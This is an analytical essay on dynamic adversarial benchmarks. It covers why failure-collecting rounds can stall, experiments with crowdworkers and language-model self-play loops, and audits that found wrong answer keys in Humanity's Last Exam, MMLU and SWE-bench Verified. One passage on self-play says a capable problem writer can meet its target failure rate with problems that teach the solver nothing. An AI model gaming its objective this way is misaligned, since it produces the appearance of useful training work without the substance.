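In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) define catastrophic forgetting as when a model classifies nearly all of a task's cases correctly right after training on it, but does hardly better than guessing on them after training on later tasks. They distinguish this from "persistent learning failure", where the model fails at the task from the beginning and continues to fail. By these definitions, case 1 is a persistent learning failure rather than forgetting, because no model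 ever gets it right. Case 1 alone keeps the vote's risk above zero.

The term "forgetting" does fit the other errors. For example, h₀ gets cases 21 to 39 right and h₁ gets them wrong. Cases 2 to 20 are an even better fit, because h₀ misses them, the next 19 models get them right after annotators report them, and h₂₀ misses them again. This is why the newest model is never better than the first. But the vote still gets these cases right, because only about one model in 20 gets any given case wrong. Forgetting therefore explains why single models fail to improve, but the vote fails to improve because of an error that no model ever corrected.

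The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because the usual remedy for forgetting is replay (training on old data alongside the new). *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can learn a new task without forgetting as long as the training objective includes past data, although model capacity, dataset size and learning rates also affect the result. A path dynamic benchmark already replays all earlier failures in every round, and capacity isn't what limits it either, because H contains a perfect classifier.

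Replay also has limits. Ding and colleagues prove that a simple neural network can forget a task even when training includes all past data, if the noise from later tasks outweighs the signal from the earlier one. In the bad sequence, old errors return instead because each failure distribution counts for less as more join the mixture, until builders can get one entirely wrong and still have a low overall error. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) describes a related trade-off in image classification, where a large store of old examples reduces forgetting but weakens the signal from new ones. Case 1 isn't diluted this way because it belongs to every failure distribution. But with equal weights, its share of the data rises towards 5% and stays there, which is too little to make builders correct it.

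### What the result depends on

The negative result is stronger because it holds under ideal conditions. The benchmark can stall even when annotators find every failure and label it correctly, the organiser has unlimited data, and the family of models includes a perfect one.

The fixed target distribution also helps the organiser, since the models don't have to adapt to a changing population. But it leaves out one good reason to keep running rounds. If people start to write about new subjects or use a system in new ways, fresh examples are valuable whether or not progress on the old population has stalled. A fresh random sample would also provide such examples, so this isn't a reason to collect failures in particular.

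**Failures in natural proportions.** This assumption works against the organiser. Case 1 stays at 5% of each failure distribution because annotators report every failure exactly as often as it occurs in D. If they noticed after two rounds that case 1 kept recurring and made it 20% of their examples from then on, it would make up about 12% of an equal mixture after three more rounds, and the next model would have to get it right. That would prevent this particular bad sequence, but others may still exist.

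Real annotators don't keep to natural proportions, but the failures they favour may not be the most persistent ones. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) deliberately departs from natural proportions. Its system for natural language inference groups a model's recurring failures and learns which groups are most useful for retraining. The reward is based on how much retraining improves results on validation data, with a penalty for forgetting and an adjustment for the cost of the data.

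**Mixing whole distributions.** An organiser who could change the weight of single cases wouldn't need annotators for this. According to *intro to boosting*, the boosting algorithm AdaBoost changes the weights after every model, raising them for the examples that model got wrong and lowering them for the others. On the 800 cases above, case 1 would have about a third of the total weight after two models had missed it, and a third model that missed it would far exceed its 10% allowance. This reweighting is easy with 800 known cases, but Shirali and colleagues object that for a real task it would require a sum over every possible case and samples from D, which may not be available.

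The theorem covers every weighted vote of the models, including one that gives all the weight to the newest model. More sophisticated ways to combine the models' answers wouldn't help much either. All 20 models give case 1 the same wrong label, and they also agree on ordinary cases where that label is correct, so no method can detect the mistake from their answers alone.

Changing which model annotators try to fool would help more. In the path design, they try to fool the newest model, even though the vote of the first three models already corrects 19 of that model's 20 errors. If they tried to fool the vote instead, they would find only case 1, and the next model would have to correct it under any mixture that gave this failure distribution more than 10% of the weight. Shirali and colleagues' hierarchical design takes this approach by collecting the failures of combined models.

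**A constant ε.** If builders improved until ε was 0.04, they could no longer ignore case 1, because its share would pass 4% after four rounds of equal mixing. They could then stall again at the new level, where the theorem's lower bound is 0.02% instead of 0.125%. Progress in model building thus lowers the bound quickly, since halving ε divides the bound by four. But this progress comes from better architectures, more computing power or more pretraining, none of which the rounds supply. Real benchmarks combine new rounds with better models. Adversarial NLI replaced BERT with RoBERTa after the first round, so a lower error rate in the second doesn't show that the collected failures were responsible. ε can also rise as the share of hard cases grows, and the bound then rises with it.

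The stall depends mainly on the models making errors in the most damaging way the guarantee allows. If each of the 20 models instead missed 20 cases at random, the chance that at least half of them would miss the same case, for any of the 800 cases, would be about one in a hundred million, so the vote would almost certainly be perfect. Schapire recounts that Kearns argued in 1988 against a similar hope, that running a weak learning procedure many times and taking a majority vote could make it accurate. A guarantee about error rates alone does not prevent a procedure from repeating the same mistakes.

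A newer theorem about votes of three shows how much depends on the errors that builders may leave in their training data. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, split a random sample of n examples into three equal parts, train one model on each and let the three vote. They allow any fixed rule for choosing the models, however unhelpful, as long as each model makes no errors on its own part of the sample. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the vote is at most a constant times

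(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / n,

which no learning method can beat by more than a constant factor. The proof begins like the one for three rounds of a dynamic benchmark, by adding up the overlaps between pairs of error sets. These overlaps shrink as n grows, because a case that is at all common will turn up in the samples, and the models must then get it right. In a path dynamic benchmark with ε = 0.1, builders may get 10% of the training data wrong no matter how much of it there is, so case 1 can turn up in every round without any model learning it.

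Real models' errors probably fall somewhere between random and the worst case. Models with similar designs and overlapping training data tend to make errors on the same cases, so they are more likely to share a blind spot than they would be by chance. The proof can't show how often such blind spots persist through many rounds, so Shirali and colleagues ran simulations to find out.

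## Experiments that ran many rounds

Shirali and colleagues used a program in place of a human annotator to find out how often real training resembles the bad sequence. Unlike people, a program can find every mistake and easily repeat the search for many rounds.

### Simulations with small networks

The researchers used two existing datasets: CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and a random subset of 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. For each, they trained a base model on the whole dataset and kept only the examples it classified correctly, roughly 70% in both cases. These examples, equally weighted, served as both the starting and the target distribution. Because the base model classifies all of them correctly, an error-free solution exists.

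Each round of the experiment trained a new network from a random start, found all its mistakes, and mixed its failure distribution into the data with equal weights. This added no new examples and only raised the weight of those that networks had misclassified. The experiment ran 100 times for 25 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 50 times for 20 rounds on SNLI, and tracked the risk of a majority vote among all the networks trained so far.

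The average risk levelled off above zero on both datasets and fluctuated more on SNLI. Wrong labels and missed failures can't explain this, since there were none. Poor generalisation to new cases can't explain it either, because the vote was scored on the examples the networks had trained on.

It is less clear that the dynamic design caused the stall. The networks were tiny, with about 40,000 adjustable parameters for images and 120,000 for text, and training may fail to find the error-free solution at that size. The simulations don't include a vote among 25 networks trained on the unweighted data, which would have been a useful comparison. They show that a path dynamic benchmark can stall with ordinary training methods, but not whether a static benchmark would have done better.

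Shirali and colleagues also measured how closely each run resembled their theoretical bad sequence. For each pair of rounds, they took the examples that both networks got wrong and calculated the share that the majority vote also got wrong. The score is the average of this share over all pairs. In the bad sequence, the only mistake the first 20 models share is on case 1, which the majority vote also gets wrong, so the score is 1. If different pairs of networks share different mistakes, the other networks can outvote them and the score is low.

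On CIFAR-10, the score after four rounds had a correlation of 0.46 with the risk after 25. On SNLI, the score after six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the risk after 20. The early risk of the vote itself predicted the final risk poorly, with correlations of 0.18 and −0.27 that could easily be due to chance. The construction in the proof therefore seems to describe something that happens in real training, but the score accounts for only about 21% of the variation in final risk on CIFAR-10 and 46% on SNLI (the squared correlations).

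The correlation of 0.18 between early and final risk suggests that many runs changed rank, which also undercuts the paper's conclusion that runs keep their relative performance. Shirali and colleagues base that conclusion on the spread between runs, which stayed about the same from round to round, but the spread can stay constant even when runs change rank.

### One round of questions written to fool a model

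Simulations can't settle what happens with human annotators, because people don't find failures in the proportions in which they naturally occur. The most carefully controlled experiment with people covers a single round. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with BERT in the loop, with ELECTRA (another pretrained language model) in the loop, or with no model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. For each passage, a worker wrote five questions and marked the answers in the text. All workers received the same base pay, and those with a model in the loop earned 15 cents extra for every question it got wrong. Over seven months, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions, at a cost of about $50,000.

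Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions must come from the way they were collected. Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with BERT as the model that workers tried to fool. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all that group's questions, including those that had not fooled it. The third came from the workers without a model. The table gives the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that were exactly correct after training on each set.

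| Training questions | Test written to fool RoBERTa | Test written to fool BERT | DROP | BioASQ | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9 | 30.2 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 37.0 |
| BERT in the loop, random choice | 21.3 | 31.3 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| No model | 12.8 | 20.0 | 24.4 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

RoBERTa did much better on other adversarial tests when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. But training on ordinary questions gave the higher score on 11 of the study's 12 other question-answering datasets. The exception was DROP, whose makers had also asked people to write questions that models got wrong. The pattern was similar when BERT was the model being trained, with ordinary questions significantly better on nine of the 12 datasets, by more than ten points on six.

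RoBERTa did better on all 12 datasets when trained on the randomly chosen questions than when trained on the fooling questions. Discarding the questions that BERT answered correctly was therefore a mistake, at least for this purpose. One likely reason is that the fooling questions were less varied. Only 50 of them in the development set began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions, presumably because workers noticed that BERT was good at questions about dates. Wrong answers may also have contributed, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

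A path dynamic benchmark would mix the failures with ordinary data. Kaushik and colleagues also tried this, adding 23,100 existing examples to each training set. RoBERTa still did better on the same 11 datasets when trained with ordinary questions than with fooling questions. This doesn't conflict with the gain from three rounds, which requires a vote among models, not just a single retrained model.

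### Twenty rounds on ten passages

More rounds might make up for an early loss, as annotators move on from one weakness to the next. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make that many rounds practical, they limited the natural language inference task to ten paragraphs and two labels, entailed or not entailed. The paragraphs came from scientific, biographical, historical and narrative texts in Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books.

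Separate groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses under three conditions:

- **No model:** workers wrote without seeing any model's answers.
- **Static model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- **Dynamic model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the organisers retrained after every round on everything this group had written so far.

Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, 550 in each round. Workers in the two adversarial groups earned a bonus for each model error that passed a later check. At least three other people labelled every hypothesis, and the organisers discarded those without strong agreement, which left 7,684, 7,102 and 6,911 in the three groups. In the last round, one worker fooled the dynamic model with a hypothesis about the physicist Michael Faraday, "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts," which the paragraph entailed.

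For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. They aimed for difficult and varied examples but had no model in the loop, so the test wasn't designed to favour either adversarial group. They later removed 21 hypotheses that too many crowdworkers labelled differently. People labelled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

Ordinary data gave the best models for the first four rounds, which agrees with the results of Kaushik and colleagues. The accuracy of these models then levelled off, and they lost their lead. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, so the latter's accuracy was about 79%. The difference is about 50 of the 979 test items and is unlikely to be due to chance. The model trained on static adversarial data did significantly better than the one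 trained on ordinary data and significantly worse than the one trained on dynamic data.

The dynamic data also helped ALBERT, a different language model that nobody had tried to fool. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with static adversarial data and 85.8% with dynamic data. The three kinds of data rank in the same order, but the advantage of dynamic over ordinary data shrinks to 16% fewer errors. Each dynamic example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still consider the dynamic data better value because ordinary data had stopped helping much.

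They attribute the advantage to more varied and complex examples with fewer artifacts. For these comparisons, they cut the datasets down to equal size.

| | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Mean length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
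| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailed, when most words also occur in the paragraph | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The evidence for greater complexity is good. The sentence structure of the dynamic examples became steadily more complicated over the 20 rounds, while that of the other two groups hardly changed. The evidence for greater variety is weaker. Dynamic hypotheses are 20% longer than ordinary ones, and longer texts contain more different words, so length could explain their 7% larger vocabulary. The drop in the similarity score is more convincing, but it is small, and static adversarial examples were slightly more alike than ordinary ones. If adversarial writing increases variety, it seems to do so only when the model keeps changing.

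The figures for artifacts need a similar correction. A model that sees only the hypothesis can score 58.5% on the ordinary examples by always guessing the more common label, but only 54.6% on the dynamic ones. The model beats this baseline by 16.9 points on ordinary data, 13.0 on static data and 15.1 on dynamic data. The hypothesis alone still reveals less about the label in the dynamic examples than in the ordinary ones, but the correction shrinks the difference from almost six points to under two.

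Wallace and colleagues also tested the final models outside the ten paragraphs, on part of MNLI and on HANS, whose examples expose models that judge entailment by shared words. The models from all three conditions scored about the same as the model they had started from. They had trained on about 700 examples per paragraph, so they may have learned mostly about these paragraphs and little about inference in general.

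### Whether this contradicts the theorem

RoBERTa's continued improvement until round 20 does not contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee of improvement after round three. The theorem describes the worst case, and nothing suggests that RoBERTa's errors fell in that pattern.

The theorem's floor is also far below the error measured in the experiment. If builders err on about 15% of their data, the final risk can remain at 0.3%, but the best model of Wallace and colleagues had an error rate of 15.6% on the expert test. The guarantee for three rounds is hardly more informative at this builder error rate, because even the tighter count, 6ε², comes to about 14%.

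Wallace and colleagues scored a single retrained model rather than a vote among models. The theorem's lower bound also applies to single models, but the proven gain does not, so the theory does not guarantee the improvement they observed.

The amount of data probably matters most. Shirali and colleagues assume unlimited data in every round, so more examples would not improve their static benchmark. In the experiment, every group started with no data and added 550 hypotheses at a time. The dynamic group could use these few examples to target what the model still got wrong, while ordinary workers increasingly wrote examples it already got right. Collecting failures therefore has an advantage that the theory excludes by assuming unlimited data. This advantage should be largest when a few thousand examples can cover much of the task, as with ten paragraphs.

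The expert test also differs from risk in the theory because it gives extra weight to difficult constructions that may be rare in ordinary hypotheses. A model therefore scores better if it has learned the kind of case that adversarial workers look for. However, the dynamic data also gave better results on a validation set that pooled examples from all three groups, a third of which were collected without a model in the loop.

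Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy on validation data had begun to level off, though the best model still scored almost nine points below people on the expert test. This looks like the predicted stall, but it could also have happened because each round adds proportionally less data. The twentieth round adds only about 5% to the accumulated data, so it would be expected to matter less than earlier rounds, whatever the workers wrote. Distinguishing these explanations would require following individual cases through the rounds to see whether annotators had repeatedly reported the remaining errors.

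### Loops in which language models write the examples

Since 2025, several teams have replaced the annotators with language models. In *LoopTool*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to call software tools with the right inputs. After each round, a program collected the training examples Qwen3-8B got wrong. A larger model checked whether Qwen3-8B or the label was at fault, then wrote new variants of the failures. The next round's data included the failures, their variants, unused ordinary examples, and examples that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly but with little confidence.

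*SQL-Zero* (2026) uses self-play, in which one copy of a model writes problems and another learns to solve them. The problems are questions to translate into database queries. The table gives accuracy after each round, on a different benchmark for each project.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 71.2% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 74.9% |
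| *SQL-Zero*, 7 billion parameters | 57.4% | 58.0% | 58.4% | – |
| *SQL-Zero*, 3 billion parameters | 43.7% | 45.3% | 44.0% | – |

The tool-use model's gains shrank from 1.8 points to 1.3 and then to 0.6. A control model that trained only on the original data for the same number of rounds levelled off by the second and got worse after the third. Because the control received no new examples, the comparison can't separate the benefit of training on failures from the benefit of new data. The no-model group of Wallace and colleagues was a better control because it did receive new examples. Repeating the failures instead of writing variants of them gave 72.4% rather than 73.0% in the second round, and 73.4% rather than 74.3% in the third. New examples of a known weakness therefore seem to help more than extra weight on the old ones.

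Unlike the inference models, this model also improved on other kinds of tasks. It scored higher than the original Qwen3-8B on five of six benchmarks unrelated to tools, including a rise from 42.3% to 46.2% on programming problems, and fell by less than half a point on the sixth. The largest gains, ten points on each of two mathematics contests, amount to only three more correct answers out of 30 in each.

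In *SQL-Zero*, the later gains were too small to count as real by the project's own standard, and they came from single training runs. The problem writer's output also became less varied. *SQL-Zero* does not conclude that the problems caused the plateau, because the solver had also become much less exploratory. Each round started from the previous round's model, so this loss of exploration accumulated.

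*RePair* (2026) found diminishing returns in a different setting, matching images to captions. One round of new examples built from the model's failures raised the share of captions ranked first for the right image from 62.6% to 63.0%. The next round produced fewer new examples and a markedly smaller gain. The paper attributes this to the common errors having gone, leaving rarer and harder ones. If so, the slowdown is partly a sign of success, unlike the bad sequence, in which the same error comes back in every round.

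Self-play is a looser test of the theorem, because the problem writer usually aims for problems that the solver gets right some of the time, and old failures need not stay in the data. But it does allow a comparison between fixed and changing opponents. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a model learned to answer questions by searching for information. When the question writer stayed fixed, scores on two separate test sets rose and then fell, but training remained stable when the question writer learned too. The dynamic condition also did better than the static one in the experiment with ten paragraphs.

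A changing opponent can still stop being useful. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the problem writer stagnates early, around the time solvers had levelled off in previous work. Standard counts of different words fail to detect this, which is another reason for caution about Wallace and colleagues' vocabulary figures. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a capable enough problem writer can always reach its target failure rate with problems that teach the solver nothing. Crowdworkers paid a bonus for every model error have a similar incentive, although a person who checks the examples can reject useless ones. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that one systematic study found that self-play collapses by default unless something filters the data and ties the rewards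 to reality.

When the tasks change between rounds, a solver's scores are a poor measure of its progress. In *SCOPE* (2026), part of the reward for two of three models fell at the start of each new round and then recovered. It fell because the problem writer had moved on to harder tasks, not because the solver had become worse. Only a test that stays the same between rounds can show whether the solver has improved.

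The largest reported gains come from *Learning What to Fail On*, which retrained a RoBERTa model on examples it had got wrong, written by one language model and checked by three others. Accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0 to 81.0% on ANLI and from 54.7 to 72.0% on MultiNLI. When retraining also included examples the model got right, accuracy was 89.2, 76.9 and 66.5%, which supports the use of failures. The absolute figures are hard to accept. A model trained only on SNLI reportedly started at 75.0% on ANLI, higher than the RoBERTa model of Nie and colleagues scored on any of ANLI's three test sets after training on all of ANLI's rounds. The test or the scoring must have differed. The paper gives only final scores, so it can't show whether later rounds contributed anything.

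Large developers also use failure-driven rounds. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates computers through their screens. Before each round, its developers refresh the training data according to what the current model fails at. They always retrain from the same earlier checkpoint, which avoids the kind of accumulated loss seen in *SQL-Zero*. For the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts each task eight times, and the developers keep only tasks that it solves at least once but not every time. This filter would exclude a task that every model fails, like case 1 in the bad sequence. For such tasks, the developers have stronger models demonstrate solutions, so the model doesn't have to discover them from its own failures.

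## How wrong and disputed labels accumulate

The theorems and simulations so far assume that every label is correct. If a label is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed. People who search for a model's failures therefore also collect mislabeled examples, which make up a larger share of what they find as the model improves.

A formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes it possible to work out how large that share is. Let θ be the share of a model's answers that are really correct, s the share of correct answers that human checkers accept, and α the share of incorrect answers that they accept by mistake. The measured accuracy is then

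r = sθ + α(1 − θ).

Suppose the checkers are right 95% of the time, so s = 0.95 and α = 0.05. A model with a true accuracy of 80% appears to fail on 23% of questions, and 17% of these apparent failures are correct answers that the checkers rejected. A model with a true accuracy of 98% appears to fail on 6.8% of questions, and 72% of these apparent failures are correct answers. The share rises because the better model makes fewer mistakes while the checkers' error rate stays the same.

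Something similar has happened on MMLU, a fixed multiple-choice test of academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of its questions. They found that the official answer was wrong for 63 of 69 disputed questions, and that the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. Those 63 questions are about 1.2% of all the questions but 91% of the disputed ones, so a new test built from the disputed questions would have consisted almost entirely of questions with wrong official answers.

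### Careless errors, unclear questions and real disagreement

A careless error is a wrong official answer to a question that has a right one. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert-level academic questions. In the technique the question covers, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept a piece if the same model played both roles. The official answer was that it would sometimes reject one because of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations, but in theory it always accepts. A strong model will be marked wrong on such a question almost every time, since it can only be marked right by making the same mistake.

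An underspecified question lacks something needed to settle on one answer, such as a definition or a constraint. A model's result then depends on whether it fills the gap the way the question writer did. Some questions also contradict themselves, such as a chemistry question in HLE that gave molecular masses no solution could satisfy.

Competent people can also understand a question and still disagree on the answer. In the melee weapons example from Adversarial NLI, two verifiers saw a contradiction and one did not, and the answer depends on how strictly one reads "good for". The majority's label became the official one, so a model that agreed with the third verifier would be marked wrong.

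Paying annotators a bonus for every model error probably encourages all three problems. Annotators can earn it by finding a real weakness, but a vague question may work just as well by leading the model to an answer that differs from theirs.

### The theorem about random labels

Shirali and colleagues study a simplified version of the problem in which a share δ of the target distribution D has random labels. A fair coin flip decides between two labels each time such a case comes up, and the true classifier f labels the rest. Every classifier is then wrong on half of the random cases.

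Theorem 3.6 in Shirali and colleagues applies when δ is larger than ε, the builders' margin of error. After the first collection of failures, random cases make up at least a constant share of the training data for on the order of δ/ε rounds. The formula in the proof gives a share of at least 1/18 for the first δ/ε rounds, however small δ is.

The first round is easy to work out. Let D₀ equal D, and let c be the share of D that has correct labels but that the first model, h₀, gets wrong. The best possible classifier errs only on half of the random cases, so its risk is δ/2. The builders' guarantee says that

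δ/2 + c ≤ δ/2 + ε,

and therefore c ≤ ε. Among h₀'s failures, the share of random cases is

(δ/2) / (δ/2 + c) ≥ 1 / (1 + 2ε/δ).

With δ = 5% and ε = 1%, h₀ fails on randomly labelled cases that make up 2.5% of D and on correctly labelled cases that make up at most 1%. Randomly labelled cases are therefore at least 2.5/3.5, or 71%, of its failures. Half of the next round's data is ordinary data, 5% of which is randomly labelled, and the other half is these failures, so at least 38% of the mixture is randomly labelled.

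The 71% depends only on the ratio of δ to ε. If an organiser cut the random cases to 0.5% while builders cut their margin to 0.1%, the share would still be 71%, so better labels don't help if models improve just as fast.

The guarantee weakens in later rounds. Ordinary data make up only 1/(t + 1) of the data for model hₜ, so hₜ may err on correctly labelled cases that make up as much as (t + 1)ε of D. These errors reduce the share of random cases among its failures. The published proof gives a simplified lower bound on that share of 1/(2(1 + 8tε/δ)), which falls to 5.6% at t = 5, only slightly above the 5% in the ordinary data.

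Much of this drop comes from the simplification. A direct count shows that random cases make up at least 1/(1 + 2(t + 1)ε/δ) of the failures of hₜ. Averaging over all parts of an equal mixture gives the second row of the table.

| Share of random cases in the data, at least | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 19% | 12% | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Direct count | 38% | 44% | 42% | 24% |

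The direct count also avoids a weak step in the proof, which treats the labels of random cases as coin flips in every round. A random case joins the failures only if its label contradicts the current model, so the labels of random cases among the failures are no longer random. The direct count still holds if the classifier family H is flexible enough to fit these selected labels and the correct ones at once.

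Random cases also make the collected failures less useful for training. With ε = 1%, h₁ could repeat at most 2% of h₀'s failures if all labels were correct. If only 29% of those failures are genuine, h₁ could repeat up to 7% of the genuine ones under the same guarantee. Random cases also limit the score a model can reach on a test built from h₀'s failures. A model that got every genuine case right would score only about 64% if its answers to the random cases were independent of h₀'s.

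Real labels are rarely as random as the coin flips the theorem assumes. Careless errors do more harm than the theorem predicts when a model learned the task elsewhere, because the model disagrees with nearly all of the wrong labels instead of half. If 5% of labels are careless errors and the model genuinely fails on 1% of examples, 83% of its recorded failures are spurious. Mild disagreement among annotators does less harm. If they split 80 to 20 on a disputed 5% of examples and the model always sides with the majority, these examples make up half of its recorded failures, given the same 1% of genuine failures. The theorem also leaves out verification, which most projects use to remove bad labels before they enter the data.

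### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE is a good test of this effect because its questions were selected to make models fail. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors. The submission site tried each question on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates and then to a public set of 2,500. HLE is not a full dynamic benchmark, because the organisers did not train new models on the questions and repeat the search.

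Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam competed for $500,000 in prizes. Reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to check every solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used both people and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published literature in 2025. The organisers ran their own audits, and Zhai and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, later went through the whole set.

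| Auditor | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% of answers wrong or misleading |
| HLE's organisers | Two samples of 200, with corrections in between | Experts disputed an estimated 15.4% |
| HLE's organisers | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disputed about 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 confirmed unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

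The gap between 29% and 18% depends partly on how disagreements between experts are settled. The organisers let several reviewers and the question's author discuss each objection. If one dissenting expert had been enough to uphold an objection, their figure would have been 25% instead of 18%. In several cases one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the official answer. The 15.4% figure is also imprecise, because a sample of 200 leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

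Zhai and colleagues revised 1,143 questions, but that count overstates the number of wrong answers because it includes corrections to explanations, which don't affect scores. After the revisions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those where the auditors had changed the question or the answer. These gains imply that such changes affected about a quarter of the text-only questions, though some only fixed notation. Models also helped flag problems and propose repairs, so the corrected answers may lean toward the answers models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions.

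The type of problem varied by field. In the biology and medicine questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, 97% of the defects in the official answers were plain errors. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors mostly could not tell whether a suspect answer was right. That partly reflects their choice to revise only questions in fields where they could reliably determine the right answer.

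The organisers removed or revised questions after their audits and paid outsiders to report errors. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would regularly update with corrections and new questions.

### A fixed test whose failures were examined

SWE-bench Verified is a fixed set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, graded by automatically running tests on a model's code. The tasks were not selected based on whether models failed them, but someone who examined the failures found the same kind of problem.

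By 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every task could therefore expect to score no more than about 84%, unless its code happened to take the form the flawed tests require.

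Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that only 5 to 10% of tasks in the whole set are invalid. The two figures can't both be right under one definition of a flawed task, and Epoch AI notes that its estimate would be near the lower end under a looser standard. By either count, flawed tasks are far more common among the failures than in the full set. A dynamic benchmark would use these failures as new data for the next round. In a fixed test, the flawed tasks keep their original share, though they still lower the scores.

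A plateau like this one is difficult to interpret without an audit. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and noted that reliable estimates of noise and of the highest achievable score are rarely available. Without these estimates, it is hard to tell whether models have stopped improving or have already answered all the sound questions.

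An audit can show how many labels are bad, but it seldom shows why. HLE's errors could come from selecting questions that models failed, from the difficulty of the subject matter, or from hurried review. High error rates also occur in tests that don't select questions by model failure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the coding test SWE-Bench Pro after finding about 30% of its tasks flawed. The article attributes the flaws to taking tasks from real projects, which left some of them too strict, too vague or misleading.

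Selection could easily have produced an error rate like HLE's. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of these passed the model screening, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Checking this would require auditing the questions that models answered correctly as well, but the published audits cover only questions that made it into the exam.

The experiment by Wallace and colleagues compares the groups more directly, because they all wrote about the same paragraphs. The researchers discarded hypotheses on which verifiers did not strongly agree. This removed 37% of the hypotheses written against a changing model and 30% of those written without one. Annotators also agree less on the examples left after adversarial filtering. Both findings fit the theory, although hard but valid examples also cause more disagreement.

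### What the remedies cost

**Repeated verification** works best against careless errors. Adversarial NLI uses two verifiers and a tie-breaker. If each verifier has a 10% chance of independently making the annotator's mistake, only about 3% of careless errors remain under this rule. But half of all coin-flip cases with two labels remain, because each verifier agrees with the annotator half the time. In the worked example above, the rule would reduce the share of random cases among the failures from 71% to 56%.

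Requiring three verifiers to agree unanimously with the annotator would reduce it to 24%, but would also remove many of the hard cases that the search for failures was meant to find. If each verifier gets an easy case right 95% of the time, 86% of easy cases pass. If each gets a hard case right only 70% of the time, 34% of hard cases pass, compared with 78% under Adversarial NLI's rule.

*VeRA* (2026) measured a similar trade-off for an automatic check on 50 items from a mathematics competition. A judge had to tell correct from altered answers in five trials. Requiring four correct judgments let one bad item through and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five let no bad items through but rejected 14 good ones.

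Expert review can catch errors that ordinary annotators would miss, but it is expensive and a single expert is not enough. In HLE's biology, chemistry and health subset, more than a quarter of the questions that one dissenting reviewer would have flagged held up after further discussion. Zhai and colleagues used two independent teams and a final round of adjudication, and still could not settle 689 questions. As the MMLU result suggests, it is cheaper to review only the questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, but this will miss any wrong official answer that the models also give.

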